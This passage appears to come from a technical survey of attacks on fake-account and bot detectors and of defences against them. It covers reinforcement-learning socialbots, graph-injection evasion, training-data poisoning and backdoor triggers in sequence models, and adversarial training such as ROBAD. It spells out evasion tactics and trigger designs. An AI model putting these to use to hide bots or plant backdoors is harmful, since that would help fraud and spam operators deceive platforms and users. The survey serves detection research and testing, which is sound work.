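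GenBot also assumes that the operator can write all 2,000 actions. Someone opening new accounts could follow such a script, but an established account can't replace what the platform has already logged. The strings leave out timing, wording and recipients, and the evolved bots didn't have to deliver spam. The target detector compared the runs of actions that accounts in a group shared, and it had no trained sequence encoder. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an LSTM that scores each account separately would detect that the order of a bot's actions is nearly random.

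### Bots that learn to collect followers

In *Socialbots on Fire*, Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2021) trained a simulated bot to gather followers who would spread its messages. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The first of the bot's two parts chooses the next action, which can be a tweet, retweet, reply or mention. If the action involves another person, the second part chooses whom to approach.

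The bot has to maximise

σ(S, G) × (1 + T),

where S is its set of followers in network G, σ is the number of people a message starting with those followers would reach, and T is the time until the detector catches the bot. Multiplying the two prevents the bot from ignoring either one. If it gains a large audience in a hurry, it loses the audience when the platform removes it, and if it lies low for months, it reaches nobody.

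The detector is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees to classify each account. Le and colleagues trained it on nearly 15,000 Twitter accounts, half of them bots, and it reached an F1 score of almost 0.90. It uses ten counts and ratios, such as the average number of tweets per time step and the ratio of retweets to tweets. In the simulation, the detector checks the bot after every 20 new actions, and the run ends if it flags the account.

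Winning followers is simple in this simulated world. Most users follow the bot after one interaction, but popular users may require three. The probability that a user with n connections requires three is

1 − (1 + s)/(1 + n),

where s is the bot's current number of followers. A bot with 9 followers has a 90% chance of needing three interactions to win someone with 99 connections. Once the bot has made the required number of attempts, the person always follows.

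Le and colleagues trained the bot on artificial networks and tested it on 90 real networks of people who had shared news articles, each with at most 1,500 users. In 98% of cases, the bot gained every user as a follower without being caught. Two comparison bots, which used the same component for choosing actions but picked followers by conventional methods, survived in 64% and 56% of cases. The successful bot usually lasted about 2,000 steps, although its training runs were only 60 steps long.

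The difference came from the order in which the bots approached people. The comparison bots went straight for the most popular users, who took repeated interactions to win over, and the detector soon caught many of these bots. The trained bot started with ordinary users, and by the time it approached popular ones, it had enough followers to win them over more easily. Operators could use the same tactic without machine learning, so it is worth including in tests.

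The 98% survival rate depends on assumptions that favor the bot. Real people can ignore a stranger indefinitely, and some will block or report the account, which would add evidence against it that the simulation leaves out. The bot also trained against the same detector used to test it, whereas a real operator would lose accounts to bans during such training. Le and colleagues did not test the bot on Botometer, a public bot-scoring service, because they wanted to limit misuse.

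The simulation again included no sequence encoder. Its random forest discards the order of actions, so two accounts with the same totals over the same period get the same score. It may be much easier for a bot to learn to keep ten summary numbers within a normal range than to fool a model that also uses the order and spacing of events. The simulation would be a useful test for TIES or a similar model, because the bot pursues a goal while evading detection and can plan hundreds of actions ahead.

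### How connections can hide an account

TIES takes its vectors for accounts and pages from a graph model, so an operator might also affect its score by adding friends or followers. Researchers have mainly studied this kind of attack on graph neural networks. These networks update an account's embedding by combining it with the embeddings of its neighbours:

h_v(new) = σ(h_v ⊕ AGG({h_w : w is connected to v})),

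where h_v is the embedding of account v, AGG summarises its neighbours, for example by taking their mean, ⊕ combines the two and σ here is a nonlinear function.

Adding a connection has much less effect on a bot that already has many neighbours. Suppose a bot has three neighbours, each contributing +1 towards a "fake" label. If the operator connects it to an account that contributes −3, the mean contribution falls from 1 to 0. If the bot has 167 such neighbours, the same connection lowers the mean only to 0.98.

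*RoBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested an operator with 200 accounts who could add connections but not remove any. The accounts were 100 simple automated bots, 50 "cyborgs" with fuller profiles, and 50 artificial accounts. A diffusion model made the artificial accounts by adding noise to the features of genuine accounts and reconstructing them with small differences. Three reinforcement-learning agents, one for each type of account, chose which connections to add. An agent earned +1 when a surrogate model mislabelled the target account and −1 otherwise.

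The surrogate was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which gives neighbours fixed weights. The six targets included another GCN, a graph attention network (GAT), which learns each neighbour's weight, and GraphSAGE, which uses a random sample of neighbours. All were trained on clean data, so this was an evasion attack. For three of the six targets, the table shows accuracy in percent before and after the attack.

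| Dataset | Connections per account | Increase in connections | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 2.7 | 15% | 91.8 → 63.2 | 92.0 → 48.2 | 95.1 → 56.6 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1.0 | 4% | 79.1 → 71.9 | 85.5 → 54.1 | 85.4 → 84.0 |
| MGTAB-Large | 0.6 | 4% | 83.3 → 70.8 | 83.4 → 72.2 | 86.5 → 84.6 |
| MGTAB | 167 | 0.35% | 78.5 → 76.1 | 73.0 → 72.2 | 85.7 → 83.4 |

The percentages in the third column are a poor measure of how much work the attack takes. A 4% increase on TwiBot-20 means about 9,100 new connections, or 46 for each controlled account, while a 15% increase on Cresci-15 means only about 2,100 new connections.

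The attack added about 0.4 connections per account on Cresci-15 and 0.6 on MGTAB, but it did serious damage only on Cresci-15, where accounts had few connections to start with. This supports the view that an added connection has more effect when an account has few neighbours, and Yang and colleagues explain the difference the same way. It also suggests that new accounts are the easiest to hide, since they have hardly any neighbours.

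GAT's small loss on MGTAB is little evidence that it resists the attack, however. About 73% of the labelled accounts there are genuine, so a model that called every account genuine would score 73%, the same as GAT before the attack. On TwiBot-20, the attack lowered GAT's score to about that of a model that called every account a bot.

GraphSAGE lost less than two points on both large, sparse datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that its sampling discards many of the added connections. That can't be the whole explanation, because GraphSAGE lost 38 points on Cresci-15. The damage also varied between runs. In five runs on Cresci-15, the GCN's accuracy after the attack averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of almost nine points.

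Adding the same number of random connections to TwiBot-20 lowered GAT's accuracy by only 0.2 points. This comparison may exaggerate the trained attack's advantage over random changes, because the random connections could join any two accounts. Only about 5% of TwiBot-20's accounts have labels, so most random connections touched no account that counted towards accuracy. A fairer comparison would connect the same 200 bots to randomly chosen targets. Accuracy also covers real and fake accounts together, so the results don't show how many bots escaped detection or how many genuine users the detectors wrongly flagged.

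### Hiding a bot with one new account

*My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) tried a much smaller attack. The operator creates one account and has it follow the target bot or one of the bot's neighbours, aiming to make the detector label both the bot and the new account as human. The attack adapts a general method from *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021). *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) developed another general method, which uses reinforcement learning. Neither of these two earlier papers attacked bot detectors.

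The attack starts with a surrogate graph network with access to users' profiles, posts and connections. A generator uses the surrogate's parameters, the target's embedding and its neighbours' average embedding to produce an embedding for the helper. Two more steps choose the connection and convert the embedding into account details, such as the number of accounts the helper follows. The generator learns to minimise the surrogate's "bot" score for the target minus its "human" score.

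On Cresci-15, 95% to 96% of target bots passed as human after the attack, depending on which of four graph models was the detector. On parts of TwiBot-22, a larger dataset, the figures were 94%, 89%, 75% and 74%. On average, the detectors flagged no more than 13% of the helpers.

These rates have no baseline because Wang and colleagues don't report how many bots the detector missed before the attack. They count a success whenever the detector labels the target as human. Only about 9% of the accounts in the TwiBot-22 samples are bots, and detectors trained on such data can miss many bots.

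The paper's own variations on the attack suggest that many of the "hidden" bots were probably undetected before the attack, because changing the method made little difference for the two detectors against which it succeeded least often. Choosing the connection at random gave success rates of 74% and 76%, and copying the target's embedding to the helper gave 74% and 75%. The generator seems to have helped more against the GCN, where the success rate was 94% with it and 86% with a copied embedding.

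The helper is also an odd account. On TwiBot-22 it can make up to 40,000 posts in 100 days, or 400 a day, yet the attack sets all its text features to zero. On a real platform, an account can't publish that many posts without any content. A sequence-based detector would have a long and very unusual log to examine, which is a good reason to use both kinds of detector together.

Little has been published on this kind of attack. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan discuss only two adversarial attacks in their survey of graph-based detection. One is this helper attack, and the other changes numerical profile features, such as the follower count, without changing the graph.

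### Connections with a time stamp

The graph models above treat all connections as if they existed at the same time. A temporal graph model also uses the time of each interaction, which limits what an attacker can do. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025) explains that information can travel through a series of connections only in time order. If Ana messages Ben on Monday and Ben messages Chloe on Tuesday, Ana's behaviour can affect Chloe's embedding. A fake account that contacts Ben on Wednesday is too late to affect Chloe through Tuesday's message.

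Early attacks on temporal graphs split the data into snapshots and required full access to the model. *Spear and Shield* (2023) attacks models that process a continuous stream of interactions. One of them is JODIE, whose recurrent networks make it closer to a sequence encoder than any other target of these graph attacks. But the attack is designed to worsen JODIE's predictions of who will interact with what, and worse predictions don't necessarily mean that a classifier would miss more banned users.

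The attack in *Spear and Shield* is poisoning, because it inserts false interactions into the training data. *LoReTTA* (2025) also poisons temporal graphs, under four restrictions meant to make the changes hard to notice. The altered graph must stay sparse, the false interactions must have plausible times, they must fall within periods when the accounts were active, and accounts must keep similar numbers of connections. A threat model for a social platform could use the same restrictions and add that some connections need another person's consent.

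### Reaching TIES through the graph

Attacking the graph could affect TIES more than appending an event would. Every event vector includes the account's own graph vector, e(u), so changing e(u) changes the model's input for the whole sequence, including events from months ago. A causal mask and max pooling limit how much new events can affect old ones, but neither would prevent this change.

A new friendship can alter e(u) only after Facebook updates the graph vectors, which it trains separately. The operator's connections are then part of the graph model's training data, so the attack becomes partly a poisoning attack. PyTorch-BigGraph learns vectors from pairs of connected accounts and does not average neighbours at each step, so the losses of GCN and GAT are a poor guide to how far e(u) would move.

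When He and colleagues attacked TIES, they removed its graph vectors. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues attacked graph models that had no sequence encoder. To test a detector that uses both, a platform could add the connections a bot operator would make to a copy of its graph, retrain the graph vectors and rescore the accounts, leaving the activity sequences and the encoder unchanged. It should then repeat the test with the same bots connected to random accounts. Retraining can shift every vector slightly, so the platform also needs a third run with no added connections to measure how many labels change from retraining alone.

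## Testing for poisoned training data

Platforms retrain their detectors because fake-account operators change their methods, but retraining also lets those operators influence the next model. Their accounts' activity since the last training round may end up in the training data, often with the wrong label. The resulting model can do well on ordinary accounts and still miss certain fakes, so a team has to test the data and the training process as well as the finished model.

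### How bad data reaches a detector

Most ways to poison the training data require only ordinary accounts. The simplest is to escape detection, because a team that labels every remaining account as genuine will mislabel the fakes it missed. If 5% of Facebook's active users are fake, as Meta estimates, about one in twenty "genuine" labels would be wrong.

Attackers can also poison training data through user reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. False reports can also target honest people, as when a group of 4chan users tried to harm CNN's app with thousands of one-star ratings.

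Labels copied from an earlier filter, like those in the Yelp and LinkedIn data, include that filter's mistakes. An operator who finds behaviour that the old filter ignores can get the new model to treat that behaviour as genuine without filing any reports.

Regular retraining can make such errors last. Some systems keep a replay buffer, a sample of old examples that they reuse in every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corrupted entry in the buffer affects all later updates. A warm start, as in TIES, might also carry a backdoor from one model to the next.

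To supply a tampered model, an attacker needs inside access that gives control over the training or the finished parameters. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) studies this attack on Jev, a released model that makes decisions such as whether to send a transaction for fraud review. Whoever trains the released version can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training examples or falsifying the feedback on which answers are correct. The experiments covered support routing, subscription cancellations and issue severity, but not fraud.

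### When missed fraud becomes training data

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated an attack in which the attacker doesn't alter any labels. The attacker has access to 30 customers' bank accounts and creates fraudulent transfers that resemble the customers' own, testing each one on a surrogate model before sending it. Any transfer that the bank's detector misses enters the training data labelled as legitimate. After the next retraining, the attacker tries larger sums.

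Over eight weeks, attackers without full knowledge of the detector stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the detector and the strategy. Their false transfers made up about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions. Attackers with full knowledge stole up to €1.03 million.

It is unclear how much of this was due to poisoning. The attack is designed to steal larger sums over time, so an undetected attacker would steal more each week even if the model never changed. If poisoning were the main cause, weekly retraining should probably have helped the attacker more than retraining every two weeks. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference, except that weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses when an attacker with full knowledge targeted a neural network. Repeating the attack on a model that is never retrained would separate the effect of poisoning from that of the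 planned increase in sums. The detectors also used summary features, such as the total sent in the past 14 days, rather than a sequence encoder.

### Backdoors in payment sequences

Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, attacked encoders much closer to those in TIES. Their models took a bank customer's purchases as input, in the form of a list of merchant categories, and predicted whether the customer would leave the bank (the Churn data, 3,890 customers), which of two age groups the customer belonged to (Age, 29,862) or whether the customer was married (Status, 721,580). The two classes in each dataset were almost equal in size.

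The basic attack uses two of the rarest merchant categories, one for each class. The attacker adds the matching category to the end of 10% of the training sequences and reverses those sequences' labels. If the backdoor works, adding the same category to a new customer's history makes the model output the wrong label.

Reversing labels directly requires inside access. An operator might get a similar effect by having many fake accounts perform a rare action and escape detection, but poisoning 10% of a training set as large as the one Facebook used for TIES would require 200,000 accounts.

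A second version, weight poisoning, starts from a trained clean model and retrains only the embeddings of the two rare categories. Each embedding has 128 numbers, so the attack changes 256 parameters. In the results below, the triggered score is the share of triggered sequences that receive the label the attacker wants, which is always the opposite of the true label.

| Dataset | Encoder | Accuracy on clean data | Triggered score | Minimum attack rate |
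|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | LSTM | 0.548 | 0.534 | 15% |
| Churn | LSTM with attention | 0.622 | 0.408 | 5% |
| Churn | Convolutional | 0.634 | 0.661 | 47% |
| Churn | Transformer | 0.641 | 0.668 | 48% |
| Age | LSTM | 0.584 | 0.764 | 60% |
| Age | LSTM with attention | 0.632 | 0.598 | 36% |
| Age | Convolutional | 0.628 | 0.477 | 17% |
| Age | Transformer | 0.637 | 0.650 | 45% |
| Status | LSTM | 0.632 | 0.863 | 78% |
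| Status | LSTM with attention | 0.632 | 0.815 | 71% |
| Status | Convolutional | 0.623 | 0.836 | 74% |
| Status | Transformer | 0.629 | 0.844 | 75% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A trigger with no effect would still score 1 − a, where a is the clean accuracy, because the model already mislabels that share of customers. If the triggered score is t, the attack must have flipped at least (t − 1 + a)/a of the model's correct labels. On Churn, the triggered score for the LSTM with attention is 0.408, barely above the 0.378 expected from a trigger with no effect.

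The backdoor worked well with every encoder on Status and unevenly on the other two datasets. All the clean models were weak, with accuracies of 0.55 to 0.64 where guessing would give 0.50, and a model's predictions are easier to change when many cases are borderline. A more accurate fake-account detector might resist the backdoor better, but we can't tell from these results.

The LSTM's score on Status is the highest but also the least reliable. The model's clean F1 averaged 0.133 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.297. Four runs at 0 and one at 0.665 would give exactly these figures, and a model gets those scores when it assigns every customer the same label. But its accuracy would then be about 0.5, which contradicts the reported 0.632.

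A trigger can consist of common categories as well as rare ones. In tests on Churn that retrained the whole model, one or two rare categories were enough, while common ones worked in runs of four or five. The trigger worked in every position on Churn, but with the LSTM on Age it worked only at the very end of the sequence. Against such a model, an operator would have to repeat the trigger after each burst of activity.

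Ermilova and colleagues also built a three-headed model, which passes the customer's embedding to three final layers. One layer detects the trigger, here a run of two categories. If it finds the trigger, the model outputs the label from the poisoned layer, and otherwise the label from the clean layer. The poisoned layer gave the attacker's label for 95% to nearly 100% of triggered sequences. That result is less impressive because each class has its own trigger, so the trigger alone determines which label to output. A supplier would also have to hide two extra output layers from anyone who inspected the model.

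### Why tests on clean accounts miss a backdoor

Comparing a delivered model's outputs with a trusted model's on held-out accounts does not reveal weight poisoning. A sequence that contains neither rare category goes through the same calculation as before the poisoning and gets exactly the same score. In all twelve cases, accuracy on clean data was unchanged to three decimal places.

The test can reveal the backdoor only if some of its accounts contain the trigger. If one account in 100,000 has performed the rare action that serves as the trigger, a test on 10,000 accounts has about a 10% chance of including at least one such account. Even then, one changed label in 10,000 would not raise concern.

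If the team has a trustworthy copy of the original model, comparing its parameters with the current ones would immediately reveal the 256 that were altered. This comparison doesn't help after a normal retraining, which changes nearly every parameter.

### Backdoors in models of normal behaviour

Some detectors train only on normal sequences and flag any that differ too much from them. Deep SVDD, for example, learns an encoder f that keeps the embeddings of normal sequences close to a centre c by minimising the average of ‖f(x) − c‖². It flags a sequence whose distance from c exceeds a threshold. *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (Cheng and Yuan, 2024) showed how a malicious company that trains such a model for a client could plant a backdoor.

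One study tests a poisoning attack on computer system logs cut into sequences of 40 entries. The attacker takes 50 normal sequences and makes 200 variants of each by replacing six entries with other normal ones. These 10,000 variants form a tenth of the training data. Two extra terms in the loss pull the variants towards the centre and towards their originals, so the model learns to ignore the six positions. The other 34 entries act as the trigger, and the attacker can later put abnormal entries in the six positions.

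A backdoor helps an attacker little when the attack needs only one abnormal entry, because clean models usually missed sequences with just one. On the Thunderbird logs, a clean Deep SVDD model missed 99.9% of sequences with one abnormal entry but only 14.2% of those with six. Cheng and Yuan report that the backdoored models still missed most sequences as the number of abnormal entries grew.

The variants contain only normal entries, so searching the training data for suspicious events would not find them. The client's own copy of the data would not contain them at all, because the supplier adds them later. The attack is less practical for someone who only runs accounts, because they could not control the loss and each account would have to reproduce 34 of the 40 events in one of the chosen sequences.

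### How close the experiments come to fake accounts

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the training data of a fake-account detector built on activity sequences. *Spear and Shield* poisons JODIE, but the attack targets its predictions of who will interact with what rather than fake-account detection. Yang and colleagues call the social graphs in their bot experiments "poisoned", but they trained the detectors on clean data.

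The closest tests on fake accounts add random errors to the labels of graph-based detectors. In *Friend or Faux*, Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020) tested a Facebook method that judges new accounts by whom they send friend requests to and who accepts. Its area under the ROC curve stayed above 0.80 for users who had sent more than 20 requests, with up to 30% of the labels reversed. In *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (2018), two detectors tolerated up to 40% wrong labels on a Facebook dataset, while another, SybilRank, did worse than random guessing when more than 20% of the labels were wrong.

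Random label errors are a mild test because they fall on all kinds of accounts, whereas an attacker's errors can all push the model toward the same false conclusion. Suppose a training set has a million accounts, only 400 of which share a particular pattern of activity. If 300 of those are fakes mislabeled as genuine, only 0.03% of all labels are wrong, but the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a genuine account.

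Recent work on poisoning behaviour sequences has mostly targeted recommender systems, which predict what a user will want next. In *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025), each fake user adds one sequence of interactions, and the model then updates on both the fake and genuine sequences. The attack needs only ordinary accounts, but its aim is to promote a product. *IndirectAD* (2025) promotes items with a small share of fake users and leaves open whether a platform's bot detection would stop them.

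Detectors in network security may be vulnerable to far smaller amounts of poison. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted working backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. In a training set of 2 million accounts, that would be 20 accounts. Network traffic differs a great deal from social activity, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for fake-account detectors, but it is a reason to test them with small amounts of poison.

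### Checking where labels came from

Label provenance is a record of who or what produced each label, when, and on what evidence. It lets a team limit any one source's influence, or retrain without that source to see what changes. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples each user can contribute, but reports no test of this. A cap would stop a few accounts from filing thousands of false reports, but it would do little against thousands of accounts that file one each.

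*SpamDam* (2024) trains a spam filter on text messages that people have reported on social media. Its 76,577 messages came from 60,941 accounts. An attacker who sent one false report from each of 770 accounts could supply about 1% of a collection that size. Recall fell by only 1.6 points when random harmless messages made up 5% of the examples labeled as spam.

When every false report contained the same brand name, a 1% share of false reports made the filter flag up to 54% of harmless messages that mentioned the brand. Overall accuracy fell by 1.58 points, about the same as with a 1% share of random false reports, so overall accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

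Provenance data should also record which accounts someone has checked and which just haven't been removed. Breuer and colleagues note that Facebook has reliable labels for most active users, but typically only after several weeks of activity. Waiting gives the platform time to catch more fakes before they enter the data as genuine, but it also means training on older behaviour.

### Holding back trusted accounts

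A team can set aside accounts that people have checked carefully, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset, and require each new model to classify them well before launch. This test can catch broad damage, such as the jump in *SpamDam*'s false-positive rate from 6% to 26% when the share of false reports rose from 45% to 50%. It might also have caught one of the four backdoored models that Cheng and Yuan tested, because that model's recall fell from 82.8% to 70.6%. The other three had slightly higher F1 scores than their clean counterparts.

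Reject On Negative Impact, a method described in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), has the same limitation. It removes training examples that lower a classifier's accuracy, so if a backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged, the method has no basis for removing the examples that planted it.

Trusted data can also help identify outliers, but poisoned data that imitates normal behaviour may not stand out. Paladini and colleagues tried two anomaly filters on six detectors against attackers with limited or no knowledge. Average losses fell in 12 of the 24 comparisons and rose in the rest. Training on artificial frauds with correct labels, a form of adversarial training, worked much better but increased false positives.

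### Searching for rare events

A rare-event audit checks for unusual actions, or short runs of actions, that have become more frequent or occur mainly with one label. It should count the accounts that contain each action as well as measure the action's share of all events. In the 10% attack on Status, each trigger would appear in about 5% of training sequences but would make up only about 0.06% of all events, because the average sequence has 90 events.

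Testers can also audit the finished model by appending each type of action to a few hundred known fake accounts and checking which actions sharply lower the scores. With the 44 action types in Facebook's test of TIES, they would try 44 single actions and 1,936 ordered pairs. WeChat Pay's 60,000 payment types make 3.6 billion pairs, far too many to try on every account. The audit will also find weaknesses to append attacks that poisoning didn't cause, so testers should repeat it on a model they trust and investigate the differences.

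This search would probably find the single-category triggers on Status, though nobody has published such a test on a fake-account detector. It would miss triggers made of longer runs of common actions and, in TIES, triggers based on a particular page or time gap. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) planted backdoors in text models by spreading the signal across ordinary words, so that no single word revealed it. The poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the training data.

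Attackers can also make whole sequences look ordinary. A standard distance test on a recommender's embeddings detected an older attack with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88 to 0.94. *AlignPoison* (2026) reports that its injected histories are harder to detect with this test. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) also builds its poisoned sequences to match the statistics of genuine behaviour.

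### Comparing one model with the next

Before launching a retrained model, a team can run it alongside the current one on the same accounts and examine every label that changes. Bursztein also recommends this, again without reporting results. Experiments by Ermilova and colleagues give some idea of what this comparison could catch. A model poisoned in the usual way, with two-category triggers, agreed with the clean model on 62% of customers in Churn, 75% in Age and 87% in Status. For the three-headed model, the figures were 81%, 71% and 89%, so the extra layers made the attack much harder to detect only on Churn.

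Two models trained on clean data would also disagree on some accounts, especially when both are as weak as these. The team therefore needs to train several models on the same trusted data and measure how much their labels normally differ. It should also keep a model from before any suspected attack, because comparing only successive versions can miss a slow change and will miss a backdoor present in both.

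Spelter and colleagues compare the suspect model with a distilled baseline, a model trained to imitate another model's outputs. They also make small changes to the input to help locate the features behind the trigger. Applying this method to activity sequences would mean comparing the two models on altered accounts as well as clean ones, because weight poisoning has no effect until the trigger appears.

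A platform can measure how well its checks detect poisoning by poisoning a private copy of its training data. One group of staff could add invented accounts with a hidden pattern, at 0.001%, 0.1% and 1% of the total. To represent an outside attacker, this group should use only actions available to an ordinary account and let the normal labelling process decide which accounts count as genuine. A second group, unaware of the pattern, would then run the checks on the data and the retrained model.

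## Training the model to resist crafted sequences

A team that can craft sequences to fool its own detector can also train the detector on them. In this method, called adversarial training, each crafted sequence keeps the correct label of the original, so the detector learns to classify both the same way. Other defences look for signs of tampering, remove suspicious events before scoring, or prove that a limited number of added events can't change the detector's prediction.

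### Training on attacked sequences

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on accounts as they are. Adversarial training aims to lower it on the most damaging version of each account that an attacker could produce:

min_θ (1/N) Σ_u max L(F_θ(x′), y_u), where the maximum is over all x′ in A(x_u).

Here θ stands for the detector's parameters, L is the loss, y_u is the account's true label, and A(x_u) is the set of sequences that the threat model allows, such as the original sequence followed by up to k new events. Nobody can check every allowed sequence, so in practice the model trains on the sequences that one particular attack finds, and a stronger attack may find sequences with a higher loss.

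Adding one harmless like to Lena's account cut its score from 0.90 to 0.40, which raises the loss on a fake account from 0.11 to 0.92. To lower that loss, training would have to move the encoder away from its halving rule, which lets one new event outweigh the message with the link. The training data should also include genuine accounts with the same kinds of added events. Otherwise, the model could learn to treat a harmless like as a sign of a fake.

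Fursov and colleagues crafted a fixed set of attacked payment histories, added them to the training data and continued training. Other methods craft new attacks at every training step, which takes more computation but keeps the attacks up to date as the model changes. On the Age 2 data, about 15,000 attacked histories were enough to resist most of the attacks, with each model trained against one particular attack. The dataset has only 6,886 customers, and the target model trained on 65% of them, so there were more than three attacked histories for every real one.

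The extent of the recovery is unclear. The researchers compared "adversarial accuracy" with the model's ordinary accuracy of about 0.66. If they used their published formula, which gives the share of unchanged predictions, a model that reached 0.66 would still have changed its prediction for about a third of customers. An attack that replaces existing payments with suggestions from a language model also remained possible after training, though it had been weaker than the gradient attacks by most measures.

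Attacks used in training should also be limited to changes that operators could make. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) applies this limit to models that search payment networks for illicit transactions. In every training pass, an attack redirects 20% of the illicit transactions, but only to other criminal accounts, and the model then trains on the altered network. A social platform could do the same with connections among accounts it knows belong to one operator.

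### How ROBAD works

ROBAD builds adversarial training into a transformer for sequences of posts. It has two levels. At the first, a transformer encoder processes each post separately, and every word can draw on the words before and after it. The result is one vector per post. At the second level, a transformer decoder processes the list of post vectors:

H₀ = [h₁, h₂, …, h_T] + W_p, H = Decoder(H₀),

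where h_t is the vector for post t and W_p marks each post's position. The decoder has a causal mask, so an added post can't change the vectors of earlier posts. But the description of ROBAD omits how the decoder's output, which has one row per post, becomes a single account embedding. If the model uses only the last row, as many transformers do, the newest post has a very direct influence on the result.

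Each account enters training twice, once with its original posts and once with a generated post at the end. The first part of the loss is the sum of the cross-entropies on the two versions, L_CE + L_CE^attack. The second part is a contrastive loss, which pulls the two versions of an account together and pushes other accounts away:

L_con = −log [exp(sim(z_u, z_u^attack)) / Σᵢ exp(sim(z_u, zᵢ))].

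Here z_u and z_u^attack come from the two embeddings of account u after a small extra network has transformed them, sim is cosine similarity, and zᵢ runs over the other sequences in the batch. With 32 accounts in a batch, each has 62 sequences from other accounts to move away from. The combined loss is

L = w · L_con + (1 − w) · (L_CE + L_CE^attack).

Suppose a fake account scores 0.90 before the attack and 0.40 after it. The two cross-entropies add up to 1.02. If the similarity of the pair is 0.6 and the other accounts have a similarity of 0, the contrastive loss is about 3.56. With w = 0.1, the total is 1.28. Raising the attacked version's score back to 0.90 would lower the total by 0.73, while raising the pair's similarity to 1 would lower it by only 0.04. At this weight, the model learns mainly from the labels, and the contrastive loss makes only a small correction.

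The best weight for the contrastive loss in the experiments was 0.1. On Yelp without an attack, F1 was 0.678 with a weight of 0, 0.708 with 0.1, 0.661 with 0.3 and 0.591 with 0.9. Wikipedia followed the same pattern. Larger weights probably lowered F1 because the contrastive loss ignores labels. About half the accounts in a batch share account u's label, and the loss pushes u away from them too, although the classifier would benefit from having the fakes close together.

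### Whether ROBAD loses the least

*ROBAD* compares the model with two other defences that use attacked sequences. The fine-tuning defence trains a model on original data, keeps a frozen copy, and then trains the model on attacked data with a penalty when its predictions move away from the copy's. The mixup defence trains a model on blends of original and attacked examples. The table shows F1, with the relative drop in brackets.

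| Dataset | Defence | No attack | PETGEN post | LLaMA post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Fine-tuning | 0.682 | 0.620 (9.1%) | 0.631 (7.5%) |
| Wikipedia | Mixup | 0.671 | 0.641 (4.5%) | 0.665 (0.9%) |
| Wikipedia | ROBAD | 0.701 | 0.695 (0.9%) | 0.697 (0.6%) |
| Yelp | Fine-tuning | 0.656 | 0.650 (0.9%) | 0.652 (0.6%) |
| Yelp | Mixup | 0.688 | 0.673 (2.2%) | 0.664 (3.5%) |
| Yelp | ROBAD | 0.708 | 0.700 (1.1%) | 0.682 (3.7%) |

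ROBAD had the smallest drop under every attack on Wikipedia but not on Yelp with LLaMA's posts, so the results don't support the paper's claim that its drop was the smallest across all the attacks. In that Yelp test, ROBAD lost 3.7%, far more than fine-tuning and slightly more than mixup and TIES. TIES, which has no defence, lost 3.5%, but that difference is too small to mean anything.

The ranking under PETGEN on Yelp depends on which published score is correct for the fine-tuning defence without an attack. Two tables give 0.656, and a third gives 0.665. Fine-tuning lost less than ROBAD if the score was 0.656, but lost 2.3%, twice as much as ROBAD, if it was 0.665. The lower score is probably correct, because the defence's published precision (0.642) and recall (0.661) imply an F1 of about 0.65. ROBAD's advertised average drop of 0.713% covers only the two Wikipedia results. Its average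 drop over all four results is about 1.6%, which is still lower than mixup's 2.8%.

A detector's F1 score after an attack matters more to a platform than the size of the drop, and ROBAD had the highest score in all four comparisons. On Yelp with LLaMA-generated posts, it scored 0.682, and the next best model scored 0.664.

The Wikipedia result is less useful than it looks. ROBAD's precision was 0.615 and its recall 0.820, and half the editors in the data are vandals, so it must have wrongly flagged about half of the genuine editors, compared with 29% for TIES. A detector that flagged everyone would have an F1 of 0.667, and no added post could reduce it. ROBAD's small drop in F1 may therefore partly reflect how many accounts it flags. On Yelp, it wrongly flagged about 28% of genuine reviewers, slightly fewer than TIES, so its gain in F1 there is more convincing.

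### Which parts of ROBAD help

Removing the adversarial part of ROBAD made it much easier to fool. On Wikipedia, F1 fell from 0.690 without an attack to 0.652 under PETGEN and 0.619 under LLaMA. On Yelp, it fell from 0.678 to 0.647 and 0.631. With the two-level transformer removed instead, F1 fell from 0.673 to 0.661 and 0.623 on Wikipedia, and from 0.664 to 0.652 and 0.642 on Yelp. The transformer therefore mainly raised the score before the attack, while the adversarial part did more to limit the drop.

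It is harder to tell which element of the adversarial part was responsible. The scores without the adversarial part, 0.690 and 0.678, are the same as those in the separate test with the contrastive weight set to 0. Under the loss formula, a model with a weight of 0 still trains on attacked sequences. If both tests used this model, ordinary adversarial training left it vulnerable and the contrastive loss produced the improvement. If neither model trained on attacked sequences, no experiment isolated the effect of the contrastive loss.

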